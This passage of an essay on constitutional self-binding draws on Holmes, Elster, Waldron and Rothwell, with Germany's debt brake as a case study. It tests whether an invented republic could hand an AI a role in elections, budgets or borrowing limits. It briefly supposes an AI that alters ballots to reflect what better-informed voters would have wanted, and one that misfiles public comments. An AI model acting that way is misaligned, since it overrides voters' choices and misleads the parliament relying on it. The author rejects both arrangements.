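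Holmes compares constitutional rules with the rules of games and of grammar. A ban on smoking regulates something people already do, but the rule that bishops move diagonally helps to create chess. Philosophers call rules like the one about bishops constitutive. Roversi's *Six Heresies on Constitutive Rules* (2019) connects the term with the philosopher John Searle, and Morin's *Three ways of misunderstanding the power of rules* traces the idea back at least to John Rawls. Grammar is the more useful comparison because, by restricting the order of our words, it lets us tell each other things we otherwise could not.

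Morin argues that, in a sense, every rule makes possible some behaviour that could not exist without it. A speed limit, for instance, makes it possible to break the speed limit. So saying that a rule enables something does little to defend the rule unless what it enables is worth having.

The comparison with grammar also doesn't explain entrenchment, since grammar changes all the time and nobody protects it with a supermajority. Holmes's reason for entrenchment, which Kis adopts, is that a group cannot settle anything if its members can always challenge the procedure. The villagers who wanted a wooden bridge would call for a different voting rule as soon as they lost the run-off. This is a good reason to fix the rule before the vote, but it does not show that changing the rule for later votes should require a two-thirds majority.

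New Zealand's parliament can change most laws by simple majority, but changing a few election rules, including the voting age and the length of a parliament's term, requires either three quarters of its members or a referendum. Parliament could repeal that protection by simple majority but has left it in place. This gives Holmes's argument some support, since a legislature with very few legal limits has chosen to make the rules for electing it harder to change.

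### Settled questions and spare effort

Fixed rules also save work. Holmes argues that people who can take their basic institutions for granted will get more done than people who must keep rebuilding them. Rothwell repeats an ancient joke that Athens passed so many new laws that an Athenian who left for three months would not recognise the city when he came back.

Holmes applies this idea across generations. Burke feared that if each generation remade the state, men would become "little better than the flies of summer". Holmes makes a similar point about democracy, arguing that founders who settle how to hold elections and pass laws spare their successors that work and free them to pursue their own aims. Ulysses knew exactly what he was guarding against, whereas a constitution serves "future aims currently unknown", a phrase of Holmes's that Consani quotes.

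Holmes also uses the example of the minimum wage, which takes away each worker's option to accept lower pay. If all workers kept that option, they might undercut one another until each earned less than she wanted. Taking it away from everyone can give each worker more of what she wanted, and in that sense, Holmes says, "collective self-binding can be an instrument of collective self-rule".

He extends the argument, more riskily, to divisive subjects that a legislature might do better to leave alone. Between 1836 and 1844 the US House of Representatives refused to consider petitions against slavery. This may have spared the members some quarrels, but it harmed the people in slavery. One has to ask who wanted the question kept open before counting the effort a rule saves as a benefit.

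### The borrower as Siren

Holmes argues that a government that binds itself to repay its debts may be resisting the Sirens of tax relief and paper money, as Ulysses resisted his, but it may also be making "a bid to become a Siren". Lenders are drawn to a borrower who cannot easily default and will charge it less interest, so the power to repudiate a debt is less valuable than it seems.

Suppose the republic's public debt is 400 billion and a credible limit would lower the average interest rate from 5 to 4 per cent. Once the treasury has replaced its old bonds, it saves 4 billion a year, which parliament can spend on schools or return to taxpayers.

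Jefferson wanted to make borrowing harder, so he would not have welcomed cheap credit. Madison's example of a country fighting off an invasion is a better argument for it, and also shows that the value of being able to borrow depends on what the money is for. Holmes presents creditworthiness as an example of an elite binding itself for its own advantage, so we cannot assume that the people will be the ones who gain. Verfassungsblog (2025) raises a more basic doubt about whether democracies can credibly commit at all, when their essence is to keep the future open to revision. That seems to me to overstate what democracy requires, because a people that can never make a believable promise has fewer options.

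### Whether choosing a procedure is a form of self-binding

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron accepts that a community needs procedures but denies that adopting one is precommitment. As Kis reports the objection, someone who precommits wants to rule out a particular decision, as Ulysses ruled out swimming to the island. A community that adopts majority voting rules out no particular decision, because whatever the majority chooses will be valid. Waldron calls adopting such a procedure "procedural pre-decision" and thinks Holmes confuses it with precommitment.

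Elster's conditions exclude any act that closes no option, which supports Waldron's view of the first procedure. A crowd without any procedure cannot make collective decisions, so it gives up nothing it could have done as a people when it adopts a procedure.

The result is different once a procedure exists. If the village switches from choosing the option with the most first-choice votes to holding a run-off, the 40 villagers who want a wooden bridge can no longer get one against the wishes of the other 60. A promise to lenders also passes Elster's test, because it removes the option of easy default and adds that of a cheap loan.

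Kis's reply to Waldron relies on such differences between procedures. He grants that some procedures are interchangeable. For example, a simple society may trace descent through either the father or the mother, so long as everyone does the same. But political procedures are rarely interchangeable. Voters who do not notice all the taxes they pay tend to underestimate the cost of public services and ask for more of them. Kis argues that elected representatives are likely to be better informed, so a referendum may well produce a different budget than an assembly would.

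A community can therefore choose a procedure to prevent bad decisions, even if it cannot identify them in advance. This aim also provides the motive that Elster requires for self-binding. A village binds itself if it adopts run-offs to stop a minority from getting its way, but not if it adopts them because the clerk finds them easy to count.

Kis is right, but the argument implies that procedures can do harm. If a procedure affects which decisions get through, a machine that merely runs it may affect them too.

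### What an AI would have to add

Holmes's argument suggests a test for any proposal to give an AI a part in public decisions. The proposal's supporters should name the ability the people would gain, then ask whether the people could gain it and still make the decision themselves. If they could, the enabling argument supports only the arrangement that leaves the decision with them. Morin's point about speed limits applies too, so the ability must be worth having.

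An AI that counts votes easily passes this test, because the people get a faster and perhaps more accurate count and still make the decision. Kis illustrates what could go wrong by imagining a voting machine that from time to time, at random, counts every "yes" as a "no" and every "no" as a "yes". The machine treats all voters equally, but they would be right to feel insulted. Kis says it violates positive responsiveness, the principle that voting for an outcome must never make it less likely.

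The principle has to apply to each count separately. If the machine reversed one vote in ten, a "yes" ballot would still make a "yes" result more likely on average, though only 80 per cent as much as under an accurate count (0.9 minus 0.1). An AI that was right nine times out of ten could pass a test of averages in the same way, which is a good reason to keep paper ballots and check them by hand. If the AI adjusted ballots to reflect what better-informed voters would have wanted, it would no longer be counting them, since a voter could mark "no" and help "yes" to win.

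Summarising public submissions is harder to judge. If 200,000 people comment on a draft budget and each comment takes five minutes to read, one official would need about ten years of full-time work to read them all. Kis believes that a community of millions is too large for anything but informal, open-ended debate. If an AI could sort the comments well enough for every serious argument to get an answer, the public would gain an ability that no large electorate has had.

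But suppose thousands of people write that they would accept less borrowing if hospitals were spared, and the AI files all their comments under "less borrowing". Parliament would then be responding to a view those people had not expressed. Parliament keeps the decision in a meaningful sense only if members can search the original comments and the writers can challenge the summary. Neither safeguard requires anyone to give up power, and a second summary by a different system would add another check at little cost.

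For the borrowing promise to work, the people must give up some control, since lenders will not rely on a limit that parliament can lift next week. How much they should give up depends on what an AI's judgment would add to a written formula. Suppose a formula applied by spreadsheet would lower the interest rate from 5 to 4.2 per cent, and an AI using its own judgment would lower it to 4. On a debt of 400 billion, the formula would save 3.2 billion a year, and the AI's judgment would save a further 800 million. The AI might also respond to a recession better than any formula could. It might provide neither benefit if lenders found its judgment harder to predict than a rule they could read.

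In both versions, the people decide what to promise and give up the power to break that promise easily. In the second, they also give up the choice of each year's figure. The enabling argument directly supports making the promise hard to break, but it supports leaving the figure to the AI only to the extent that the AI's judgment makes the promise more credible or easier to keep.

An AI that writes the whole budget, by contrast, would add little to parliament's powers, since parliament can already pass a budget. If the AI would draft a better one, parliament can ask for the draft, amend it and vote on it, getting most of the benefit while keeping the decision. If members fail to agree, last year's budget can carry over. Lenders may care how much the state borrows, but they do not need an AI to divide the money between schools and the army.

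A defender might argue from Holmes's point about spare effort that a parliament relieved of the budget could attend to other things, but most of those things cost money. A parliament that wanted smaller classes or a new hospital would depend on the AI to fund them. Grammar leaves speakers free to choose what to say, and a good rule of procedure leaves a parliament free to choose what to do, whereas this arrangement would make parliament's choices for it.

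Consani objects that if Holmes judges democracy by its results, he would have to count even a technocracy or a monarchy as democratic so long as it protected rights and welfare. The objection has some force against his defence of taking subjects off the agenda, but much less against his argument about procedures and promises, which concerns what a people is able to do. That argument does not support letting an AI decide the budget for them. Supporters of such an AI would have to show that it decides better than parliament, and that this is reason enough to let it decide.

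## Whether constitution-makers bind themselves or other people

The Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip commented on Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* that in politics people never try to bind themselves, "only to bind others". The comment helped to change Elster's mind. In *Preface and Acknowledgments*, from *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) calls it "too stark", but he now thinks it closer to the truth than the idea that self-binding is the essence of constitution-making. He points out that Ulysses bound himself to the mast but also bound the rowers by putting wax in their ears, though they might have liked to hear the song too.

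The invented republic adopted its borrowing limit by 51 per cent to 49. If Seip is right, people who say the republic tied its own hands may be describing some citizens tying the hands of the rest.

### A king, a shrinking majority and a narrow electorate

Elster's clearest case of constitution-makers binding someone else comes from the French Revolution. In July 1789 Louis XVI massed troops around Versailles, where the constituent assembly was meeting, and in September he summoned a regiment from Flanders. These moves set off the risings of 14 July and early October, and the assembly prevailed. Its constitution of September 1791 forbade the king to bring troops within 30,000 toises (about 59 kilometres) of the legislature unless the legislature asked for them or agreed. Louis had no say in this clause, because the veto the constitution gave him did not extend to the constitution itself.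 The deputies had good reason to keep their rival's soldiers away.

Elster imagines a harder case, in which a constituent assembly votes by simple majority to protect certain property rights from ordinary legislation and requires a two-thirds majority in any later legislature to remove the protection. The majority bound the members who voted against the clause, even though the people as a whole appears to have limited itself. One could avoid this conclusion by agreeing with the Abbé Sieyès, a leading deputy of 1789, that a majority's opinion becomes the general will as soon as the majority has spoken. The French assembly took this idea seriously enough to keep no record of how many deputies had voted for and against each proposal. Elster finds the idea impossible to accept. Voters who lose may have excellent reasons to obey the result without having willed it.

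The majority in the assembly may also be a minority in the country. If only men of property can vote, and they expect the vote to spread, they can use a supermajority rule to protect themselves from the future electorate. Elster quotes the scholar Thornton Anderson, who thought that the American framers did this to defend property against the majorities of non-owners they expected, and that they left their descendants a system that adapts badly.

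Even with universal suffrage, a majority can bind future voters in the same way. Suppose that 51 per cent of the framers favour strong property rights but fear that they will soon be outnumbered. If they pass an ordinary law, their opponents can repeal it after winning over two people in every hundred. If they instead require 67 per cent for repeal, their policy survives as long as 34 per cent still support it. Elster refuses to call this self-binding. The republic's borrowing limit involves nearly the same percentages.

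Framers can be cruder than this. Elster, in *The Political Psychology of Constitution-Making*, sorts their motives into reason, interest and passion. His examples of interest include the constitution drafted by Napoleon's senate in April 1814. After Napoleon's defeat, the allies wanted the return of the Bourbon kings to look like the wish of the French nation, so they needed the senate to ask for it. The senators drafted a constitution that gave themselves strong political powers and extravagant economic privileges. The draft caused such indignation that Louis XVIII was able to defeat their plans.

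More often, constitution-makers defend their own interest with a respectable argument. Large parties recommend majoritarian elections, saying they make a country governable, and small parties recommend proportional ones, saying they represent people fairly. Both arguments may be sound, but each party favors the system that would give it more seats.

### Cases that survive the retraction

Elster only partly agrees with Seip. Hungary's constituent parliament of 1989 to 1990 set up a powerful constitutional court that could strike down parliament's own laws, and he counts this as an explicit act of self-binding. Romania's assembly of 1991, by contrast, allowed its court's decisions to be overturned. Elster also counts as self-binding the Czech parliament's decision in 1992 to bar the government from running the central bank. Where a government emerges from the majority in parliament, members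 of that majority who restrict the government are limiting a power that they and their leaders would otherwise use, even though the restriction applies to another branch of the state.

Whether constitution-makers bind themselves depends partly on whether they will still be there when the rules apply. Elster (2006), in *Legislatures as Constituent Assemblies*, argues that a legislature that sets the rules for future legislatures can bind "itself", at least loosely. A convention that meets only to write a constitution and then disbands cannot, because it no longer exists when the rules apply. The French deputies of 1791 had also voted to bar themselves from the next legislature, so most of the limits they put on legislators would restrain other men first.

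This creates a trade-off in deciding whether a constituent assembly should also make ordinary laws, which *Design Processes* lists among the features a designer might adjust. Framers who expect to sit in parliament have a motive to give it too much power, which is a reason to keep the two jobs apart. But framers who will never sit there can hardly claim to be binding themselves. The republic's parliament and most of its voters would still be there in year two, so there is at least a continuing self that the borrowing limit might bind.

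### The mistake about elections

In *Ulises revisitado*, Elster calls the three questions about self-binding the functional, explanatory and normative uses of the idea. The functional use concerns only a rule's good effects. For example, a supermajority requirement for amendments may prevent majorities from cycling among the same options, although nobody adopted it for that purpose. The explanatory use requires that the constitution's makers meant to limit themselves and their successors, as Hungary's did with their court. The normative use concerns restraints that a country might add, such as term limits for politicians. It requires showing that the matter needs regulating and that the rule belongs in the constitution rather than in an ordinary law.

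Elster's mistake about elections was to move from the first use to the second. Voters who cannot recall their representatives at will may be safer from their own impulses, but it does not follow that they gave up the power for that reason. He now thinks the explanation surely has more to do with what politicians wanted. The mistake embarrassed him because *Ulysses and the Sirens* was partly an attack on explaining institutions by their useful effects.

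He notes that prominent figures had held the same view before him. In 1789 the deputy Lally-Tollendal told the French assembly that the two houses of the British parliament had once given executive powers back to the crown to protect the people from parliament itself. His account is generous about the two houses' motives.

Elster still leaves room for part of his old claim. The good effects of an institution may explain why people keep it, even if its founders had different aims. He gives the changing justifications for second chambers as an example. This suggests that a later vote to renew the arrangement would be better evidence about the republic than its founding vote. If, in year 12, a parliament with a very different membership renewed the arrangement because it had found the limit useful against its own habits, that would be much closer to self-binding, even if the original 51 per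 cent had only wanted to thwart their opponents.

### Why no group can be the sober one

These examples rest on a more general objection. A person binds himself because he is divided, but Elster thinks that one part of him can make long-term plans and hold back the short-sighted parts, and that this part in some sense governs. A society has no such part. It has "neither an ego nor an id", as *Ulysses Unbound* puts it in a phrase Rothwell quotes, and no group of its members has an inherent right to speak for the long-term interest of all.

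In earlier centuries the educated elite saw itself as the governing part of society, with a duty to restrain the majority's passions. Many of the American framers thought they were protecting the majority from its own lasting interests and passions. On another view, they were a minority protecting itself. Elster believes that comparing an elite to a person's better judgment is no longer convincing, if it ever was. He says that people who claim to represent everyone's long-term interest are usually opportunistic and hypocritical.

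Elster gives an example from Norway, his own country. A party there proposed a constitutional amendment to reserve oil revenue above a certain level for future pensions. Its stated aim was to protect future generations, but Elster thinks the more important aim was to win older people's votes. The proposal might still have been good policy, but it failed.

This is why Elster ranks the restraint of passion last among the reasons for constitutional precommitment. Restraining passion requires one group to declare itself rational and another ruled by passion. He ranks stability first, because people plan and invest further ahead when they can rely on their basic rights, and political parties work better within a settled framework. He ranks time inconsistency second. Neither of these two reasons requires anyone to judge which citizens are rational.

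The political scientists Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi took the criticism further, arguing that whatever pressures push a state into bad interventions will also push it into bad commitments. Elster disagrees, and he seems right to. Lobbying and the wish for re-election may well corrupt both interventions and commitments. But even a government that cares only about the public good can end up with needless inflation because nobody believes its promises, which gives it a straightforward motive to restrict itself. Seip's remark therefore weakens the story about drunken Peter much more than the story about lenders.

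### Calm hours are rare

Peter must act while he is sober, but framers seldom work in calm conditions. Elster (1995), in *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process*, surveys constitution-making in Europe and North America since the late eighteenth century and finds that new constitutions almost always follow a crisis or exceptional event. He lists eight kinds of circumstance, including economic crisis, revolution, defeat in war and fear that a regime is about to collapse. France in 1789 had ruined finances, a disastrous harvest and a harsh winter. De Gaulle imposed the constitution of 1958 in the shadow of a military rebellion.

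The American case is less clear. The economy was prosperous in 1787, but many people believed that the states were governing badly and that worse would follow. Elster says that to explain what the framers did, it matters more that people held these beliefs than whether they were accurate. His clearest exception is Sweden, which adopted its 1974 constitution in entirely undramatic circumstances, after almost two decades of work by two commissions.

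A crisis does not always impair people's judgment. A republic that had just been through a debt crisis would know what heavy borrowing can do, and that knowledge would be useful because it was specific, as Circe's warning was to Ulysses. But the republic would probably design its borrowing limit to prevent the crisis it remembered, and might make it too strict for the next recession.

Elster considers having a constitution take effect only after a delay of, say, ten years. Its makers could not then easily tell which clauses would favour their own side, and their short-term partisan motives would matter much less. He calls the idea utopian, and perhaps undesirable for other reasons too, because a country in crisis usually can't wait that long. This objection is weaker for a single rule, such as a borrowing limit, than for a whole constitution.

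Delay does not protect minorities from a prejudice that will still be there in ten years. Bulgaria's constitution-makers were hostile toward Turks, and much of the protection they gave minorities was a response to pressure from the Council of Europe. Occupying powers have sometimes gone further. The Western powers tried to force a decentralised structure on West Germany in 1949 to prevent a revival of German nationalism, and the American occupation forces wrote Japan's 1946 constitution themselves. Elster does not consider any of this self-binding. He sees it as part of politicians' perennial tendency to get their way by binding others, whether or not those others benefit.

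A borrowing limit can conceal a prejudice of this kind. Suppose most voters dislike a minority that depends heavily on public housing. They may welcome a limit that makes the housing budget easy to cut. They will not think to guard against their dislike, because they do not see it as a weakness.

### Whether it matters who tied the knot

Elster's phrase about others who may or may not benefit leaves open that a rule can be good for people who never chose it. The Turks in Bulgaria were presumably better off for the Council of Europe's interference, and it would be odd to want the protection removed because the wrong people had asked for it. In the terms of *Ulises revisitado*, the functional case for a rule can hold even when the explanatory case fails.

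This reply preserves much of the argument, but it gives up the part of the Ulysses story that made the ropes acceptable. The crew ignored Ulysses' signals because he had told them to. Without that order, they would have needed another justification for overruling him, such as that they knew better. Someone who defends the borrowing limit only by its benefits is in the same position. If the benefits are enough to justify the limit, they would justify it even if the republic had voted 51 to 49 against the AI, and most of the limit's supporters would presumably not want to say that.

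The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin tried to preserve the idea of self-binding by counting the whole political community as the self. In a passage that Rothwell quotes, he argues that the community's act is in some sense the act of each genuine member, including those who voted against it, just as a team's defeat belongs to a player who played well. The 49 per cent would then have bound themselves through their community, and so would their grandchildren. But this argument applies however the majority behaves, so a majority that entrenched its own privileges would also have acted for everyone. Dworkin can answer that people whom a community treats unfairly are not genuine members in his sense, but then his argument depends on fair treatment, and one has to settle whether the limit is fair to the 49 per cent before calling it their own act.

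Rothwell's reply is bolder. She thinks critics and defenders of constitutional precommitment both wrongly believe that a commitment is real only if it is self-imposed, a belief she calls the agent-dependent condition. On her account, commitments are relations between options. If X rules out Y, anyone who chooses X has to do without Y, whether or not he wanted that consequence. Some commitments come from nature, such as the need for food, and others from shared human practices, such as law. Nobody chooses these for himself, but a person can complete a commitment, break it or, in some cases, undo it.

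Rothwell applies this to constitutions by arguing that people cannot survive without some kind of society, and that a society will not last if too many of its members leave, revolt or die. A society is therefore committed to certain protections before anyone writes them down, and a sensible constitution takes them into account. She concludes that a generation can have constitutional commitments that it never chose. She admits that this makes such limits undemocratic, but considers that "quite the point of a constitution".

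Rothwell's argument usefully corrects the idea that nothing can commit us unless we have agreed to it. A child born in the republic in year three will inherit its debts, its treaties and its borrowing limit, and it would be strange to say that none of these commits her. But the comparison with Ulysses was supposed to show how a people could accept a limit and still rule itself. Rothwell keeps the idea of commitment but gives up the claim that the committed people still rules itself. She uses "commit" without implying that the commitment is morally good, so even an occupying army's decree could commit a people in her sense.

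Her starting point also supports less than a defender of the AI needs. Even if a society must avoid ruinous debt to last, it does not follow that an AI should set the limit, or that leaving the arrangement should require two thirds of two parliaments. If anything, her worry about people who leave or revolt counts against a limit that nearly half the voters opposed from the start. Rothwell herself says that asking people what they want is easier than guessing.

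### The 51, the 49 and the children

Whether the republic has bound itself depends partly on how many of the people bound by the limit once voted for it. Suppose that members of parliament divide as the voters do, that repeal needs 67 votes in every 100, and that none of the original opponents changes sides. As supporters change their minds, the limit stays in force until 67 voters in every 100 want it repealed. Just before that point, it binds 66 against their wishes. Some of those 66 once voted for the limit, and they can be said to have bound themselves.

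| Original vote for the limit | Opponents from the start | Supporters who changed their minds | Share of the 66 who bound themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 49 | 17 | 26% |
| 67 | 33 | 33 | 50% |
| 90 | 10 | 56 | 85% |

With the republic's actual vote, at most about a quarter of the people whom the limit frustrates ever agreed to it, and the share is lower at every earlier stage. On the first day it is zero, since everyone who objects to the limit voted against it. If the republic needed 67 votes to adopt the limit as well as to repeal it, it would have a much better claim to be binding itself, though it might never adopt one.

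Low turnout weakens the claim further. If six in ten eligible voters took part, the 51 per cent who won were about 31 per cent of the electorate.

The table also leaves out people who were too young to vote on the limit. If the voting age is 18, this group includes everyone aged 18 to 32 in year 15. People born after the vote start to reach voting age in year 18, two years before the arrangement expires. Rothwell recounts that Elster, in *Ulysses and the Sirens*, had noticed that each generation wants to be free of its predecessors but able to bind its successors. Elster concluded that later generations have no duty to feel bound and no right to bind the generations after them.

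Still, a borrowing limit is an unusual way to bind descendants, because without it their parents might bind them more tightly with large debts. Younger citizens lose some freedom to borrow in years 15 to 20, but they may gain from the restraint that older voters had to show in years one to 14. If that restraint left the railways unrepaired, they may not gain at all. Jefferson's complaint about the dead is weaker against this limit than against a rule that favoured the generation that made it.

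The burden will also be uneven among the 51. A retired bondholder who votes for the limit gives up very little, and may gain if it makes her bonds safer. A building worker whose job depends on public projects gives up much more. If the 51 were mostly people like the bondholder and the 49 mostly people like the worker, the vote would be more like Elster's property owners binding others than like Ulysses binding himself.

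### The people who make the AI

Like a constitution, a borrowing limit set by an AI depends on the people who draft the law, but it also depends on the people who write the AI's instructions and train it. If the limit follows a fixed formula, the AI's makers have little to decide, because the law determines the result and anyone can check the calculation. When the AI uses its own judgment, somebody has to decide how heavily it weighs debt against unemployment. If the law does not settle this, the AI's makers will, perhaps without noticing that they have made a political choice.

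The AI's makers might be a company in another country. The limit would then never affect a school or hospital they use, so they would be more like the occupying powers of 1949 than like Ulysses or his crew. They might instead be officials in the republic's own finance ministry, which has an interest in keeping other ministries short of money. Elster cites an observer who said that the senators on the committee that discussed the French constitution of 1958 thought of themselves as essentially representing the Senate. Elster also thinks that people tend to believe the institution they belong to serves the public interest. The makers of an AI could favour their own side in this way with a clear conscience.

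The two-thirds rule also introduces a commercial interest. If the law names a particular supplier, a rule meant to keep parliament from borrowing also keeps it from changing supplier for 20 years. The company would have a strong reason to praise self-restraint, so lenders and voters should probably discount its advice. The republic could avoid some of this by entrenching the limit and its aim, while opening the choice of supplier to competition every few years.

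### How to recognise real self-binding

The same clause can restrain the people who wrote it or their opponents, so whether it is self-binding depends on what its supporters expect. A finance minister who expects to hold office for ten years and asks for a limit on her own budgets is binding herself much as Ulysses did. If she expects to lose the election in the spring, she is mainly limiting her successor. Opinion polls from the months before the vote would be better evidence of these expectations than speeches.

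Exemptions also help show whom a limit binds. If the law lets the government borrow freely for defence and farm subsidies, and these are what the limit's supporters care about most, the limit blocks only spending they did not want. One could also ask supporters whether they would still back the arrangement if their opponents chose who trained the AI. If they would not, they are relying on their allies to build the AI, rather than on the AI itself.

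Some framers have passed such tests. Elster mentions Madison, who was willing to let the people elect the president directly although this would have put his own southern states at a disadvantage. The German Social Democrats wrote votes for women into the Weimar constitution of 1919, knowing that it would cost them votes. In 1990 Václav Havel insisted on a proportional electoral system that made room in the constituent assembly for his former Communist enemies. One of his close associates said they were "winners that accepted a degree of self-limitation". Seip's remark is therefore too stark, since these people gave up advantages they could have taken, even if not all of them were binding themselves in the strict sense.

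Past behaviour also helps show whether supporters are binding themselves. Elster points out that people who use a principle in public find it hard to drop when it no longer suits them. A party that says borrowing robs the young should have opposed last year's tax cut if the government borrowed to pay for it. He also observes that an argument which fits its author's interests too closely tends not to convince anyone, so clever framers blur the fit. Some of those who wanted to keep the vote for the rich proposed a literacy test instead of a property test, since a few rich men could not read and a few poor men could. The republic's bondholders might accept a small inconvenience, such as a modest tax on bonds, to make a limit that protects them look like a sacrifice. A sign of self-binding is therefore more convincing when the supporters give up something they would really miss.

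## What keeps a people from untying itself

Suppose the republic's 51 per cent sincerely mean to restrain themselves. In year six, a new parliament wants to borrow more than the AI allows. It controls the treasury and the police, and it can dismiss officials who object. Ulysses stayed at the mast because he could not reach the knots, and the crew who could reach them had orders not to untie him. It is much harder to identify what would stop a whole people from undoing its own restraints.

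Elster's second doubt about constitutional self-binding is that nothing outside a society can hold it to its decisions, as a bank can hold a person to his. This doubt would remain even if nobody were trying to bind anyone else. In *Ulises revisitado*, Elster gives the example of an heir who fears that he will squander a large inheritance, so he buys a certificate that he can't turn into cash for a year. If he changes his mind before then, the bank will refuse to pay him.

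He allows one exception, for international institutions with powers of enforcement, such as the International Monetary Fund. The Fund lends to governments in difficulty, usually in instalments, and can stop paying if they break the agreed conditions. This gives it strong power over a country only while that country needs the money. On 5 July 2015, 61 per cent of Greek voters rejected the terms that the Fund and Greece's European creditors had proposed for further loans. Eight days later, with the banks closed, the government accepted terms at least as strict. The lenders had enforced their conditions, but few Greeks would have said they were helping Greece keep a commitment of its own.

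### Why an all-powerful ruler cannot make a promise

In *The Paradox of Omnipotence*, the legal scholar David Law (2005) connects Elster's doubt with the old puzzle of whether God can make a stone too heavy for God to lift. Law explains that a ruler who can make any law can also unmake it, so nobody has much reason to trust his promises.

Law takes his main example from the economic historians Douglass North and Barry Weingast. In the early seventeenth century, the kings of England and France often seized wealth and repudiated debts, so lenders charged them higher interest than they charged rich subjects. After England's revolution of 1688, only Parliament could authorise taxes, and the king could no longer dismiss judges at will. The Crown then borrowed far more than before, at much lower rates. The French monarchy never made such a change and went bankrupt.

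Elster finds the same problem in China in the 1980s. The government had freed agriculture from central control, but farmers could not be sure of keeping their profits, and they often spent them on luxuries instead of improving their land. China's leaders may have wanted to promise not to interfere, but because they held all the power, they had no way to bind themselves to that promise.

England divided power so that one part of the state controlled whether another could escape its commitments. Law points out that this only moved the problem from the Crown to Parliament, which could not bind itself either. He wrote in 2005 that British courts would almost certainly accept legislation to leave the European Union, which Britain left in 2020.

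A society can therefore hold its government to a promise by putting judges or a central bank in charge of it. They are outside the government but part of the society, and they depend on other people to carry out their decisions. They can stop a minister, and often a narrow majority, but they will struggle if most of the country wants to break the promise.

### Five devices and their purposes

Elster lists three ways a person can bind himself: making a choice impossible, more costly or slower. The first and third also work for constitutions. The second mostly does not, though he counts Norway's rule about public instructions to the central bank as a partial exception. Constitutions can also use supermajorities and the separation of powers, which a single person cannot.

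| Device | Example | Reason for binding that it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Impossibility | Germany's ban on amending its core constitutional principles | Passion, especially lasting hostility to a minority |
| Cost | Norway's public instructions to its central bank | Promises that it will pay to break |
| Delay | Sweden's requirement that two parliaments approve an amendment | Passing anger or fear, and procrastination |
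| Supermajority | Two thirds of Congress to override a presidential veto | Lasting interests of a majority, and the need for stability |
| Separation of powers | The Czech ban on the government running the central bank | Promises that it will pay to break |

Unlike the other devices, delay need not rule out any particular decision. A saver may turn out to have a good reason to withdraw her money early, and a delay only makes her less likely to do so on a whim.

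Separating powers can strengthen the institution that guards a commitment, even though it takes powers away from that institution. If the law forbids a central bank to finance the government's deficit, ministers gain nothing by pressuring it to do so. Similarly, lobbying an AI that cannot grant exceptions achieves little.

The republic's borrowing limit combines delay, a supermajority and a separate keeper. But each device works only if something else protects it. Elster gives an example from Poland, where a clause surviving from the communist constitution let parliament overturn rulings of the constitutional court. The clause did not say what majority this required, so it was set at two thirds by an ordinary law, which parliament could change by a simple majority. Elster calls the two-thirds rule essentially fictitious, because a bare majority could first lower the threshold and then overturn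 the ruling.

In October 1992 the Sejm, Poland's lower house, similarly changed its own rules so that it could pass an interim constitution without the Senate's amendments. Until then, the Sejm had needed a two-thirds vote to reject a Senate amendment to a constitutional law. Under the new rule, an amendment needed a two-thirds vote to survive, so about a third of the deputies could defeat it. The Sejm then rejected the Senate's changes.

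The republic could make the same mistake by entrenching the AI's authority but leaving ordinary law to define "borrowing" or to set the budget of the office that runs the AI. A simple majority in parliament could then keep the borrowing limit but stop counting railway bonds as debt.

Even a clause that no majority may amend does not strictly bind a society. The German and Romanian constitutions each contain an article listing the provisions that nobody may change, but neither article lists itself. A parliament might try to repeal the list first, though Germany's constitutional court can strike down amendments it considers contrary to the constitution's fundamental principles. People can also break the rules. In 1962 President de Gaulle wanted voters to elect the president directly, so he ignored the amendment procedures and called a referendum under an article that most jurists thought did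 not apply. The voters approved, and France has elected its presidents directly ever since.

### Tocqueville's warning

If a people can always break its constitution, making it harder to change may only make a break more likely. Elster quotes Alexis de Tocqueville, who helped draft the French constitution of 1848 and thought it less dangerous to make orderly change easy than to try to make a form of government last for ever. He compared the French to lunatics whom one must avoid tying up because the restraint might enrage them.

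The committee did not follow his advice. The new constitution barred the president from standing again at the end of his four-year term, and an amendment needed three quarters of the assembly's votes. By 1851 the president, Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte, wanted a second term. In July the assembly voted 446 to 278 for revision, a majority of 62 per cent but nearly a hundred votes fewer than an amendment needed. In December he seized power with the army's help.

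He might have done so anyway, and a second term won legally might have ended just as badly. But the three-quarters rule left the president and a majority of the assembly no lawful way to get what they wanted, while the president still commanded troops. An entrenched rule can safely frustrate a large majority only if those who command force are willing to obey it.

### Germany's debt brake

Germany has tried something close to the republic's borrowing limit, without an AI. On 29 May 2009 the Bundestag, the lower house, voted 418 to 109, with 48 abstentions, to write a "debt brake" into the constitution. The amendment needed 408 votes. The rule limits the federal government's borrowing to 0.35 per cent of national output a year, after adjusting for the state of the economy, and originally allowed the 16 states no such borrowing. The full federal limit applied only from 2016 and the states'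 limit from 2020, which is almost exactly Elster's delay between adopting a rule and applying it.

For the rest of the decade, the brake was easy to comply with. The economy grew, interest rates fell, and the federal government ran balanced budgets or surpluses from 2014 to 2019. It is hard to tell how much of this restraint was due to the rule.

The limit was first seriously tested in the pandemic, when parliament suspended it for 2020, 2021 and 2022 under an emergency clause. In January 2022 parliament also approved a government plan to move 60 billion euros of unused permission to borrow for the pandemic into a fund for climate and industrial projects, to be spent in later years. In June, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it acted more openly and amended the constitution to allow a 100 billion euro fund for the armed forces outside the limit. The constitutional court declared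 the 60 billion euro transfer void in November 2023. The government accepted the ruling, suspended the limit for 2023 as well, and quarrelled over how to fill the gap for the next year, before the coalition collapsed in November 2024.

The court had no troops, yet its ruling cost the government 60 billion euros and contributed to its fall. So Elster's doubt is too strong if he means that no one inside a society can enforce a rule against those in power. But sixteen months after the ruling, the main parties loosened the rule themselves.

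The Christian Democrats promised in the February 2025 election campaign to keep Germany's debt brake, but within two weeks of winning they agreed with the Social Democrats to change it. Two parties that opposed the plan, the far-right AfD and the Left, would together hold 216 of the 630 seats in the new Bundestag, just over the third they needed to block an amendment. So the majority recalled the outgoing Bundestag, elected in 2021, before the new one first met on 25 March. The outgoing Bundestag passed the change on 18 March with just over 510 votes, when 489 were enough. The upper house approved it three days later with 53 of 69 votes.

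The amendments exempt most spending on defence and security above 1 per cent of national output. They create a 500 billion euro fund for infrastructure and climate projects, to be spent over 12 years, and allow the states together to borrow up to 0.35 per cent of output. By the summer the new government planned to borrow nearly 850 billion euros between 2025 and 2029. The yield on ten-year German bonds had risen by about 0.3 percentage points on the day after the parties announced their plan, one of the largest daily rises in decades, but Germany still borrowed more cheaply than France or Italy.

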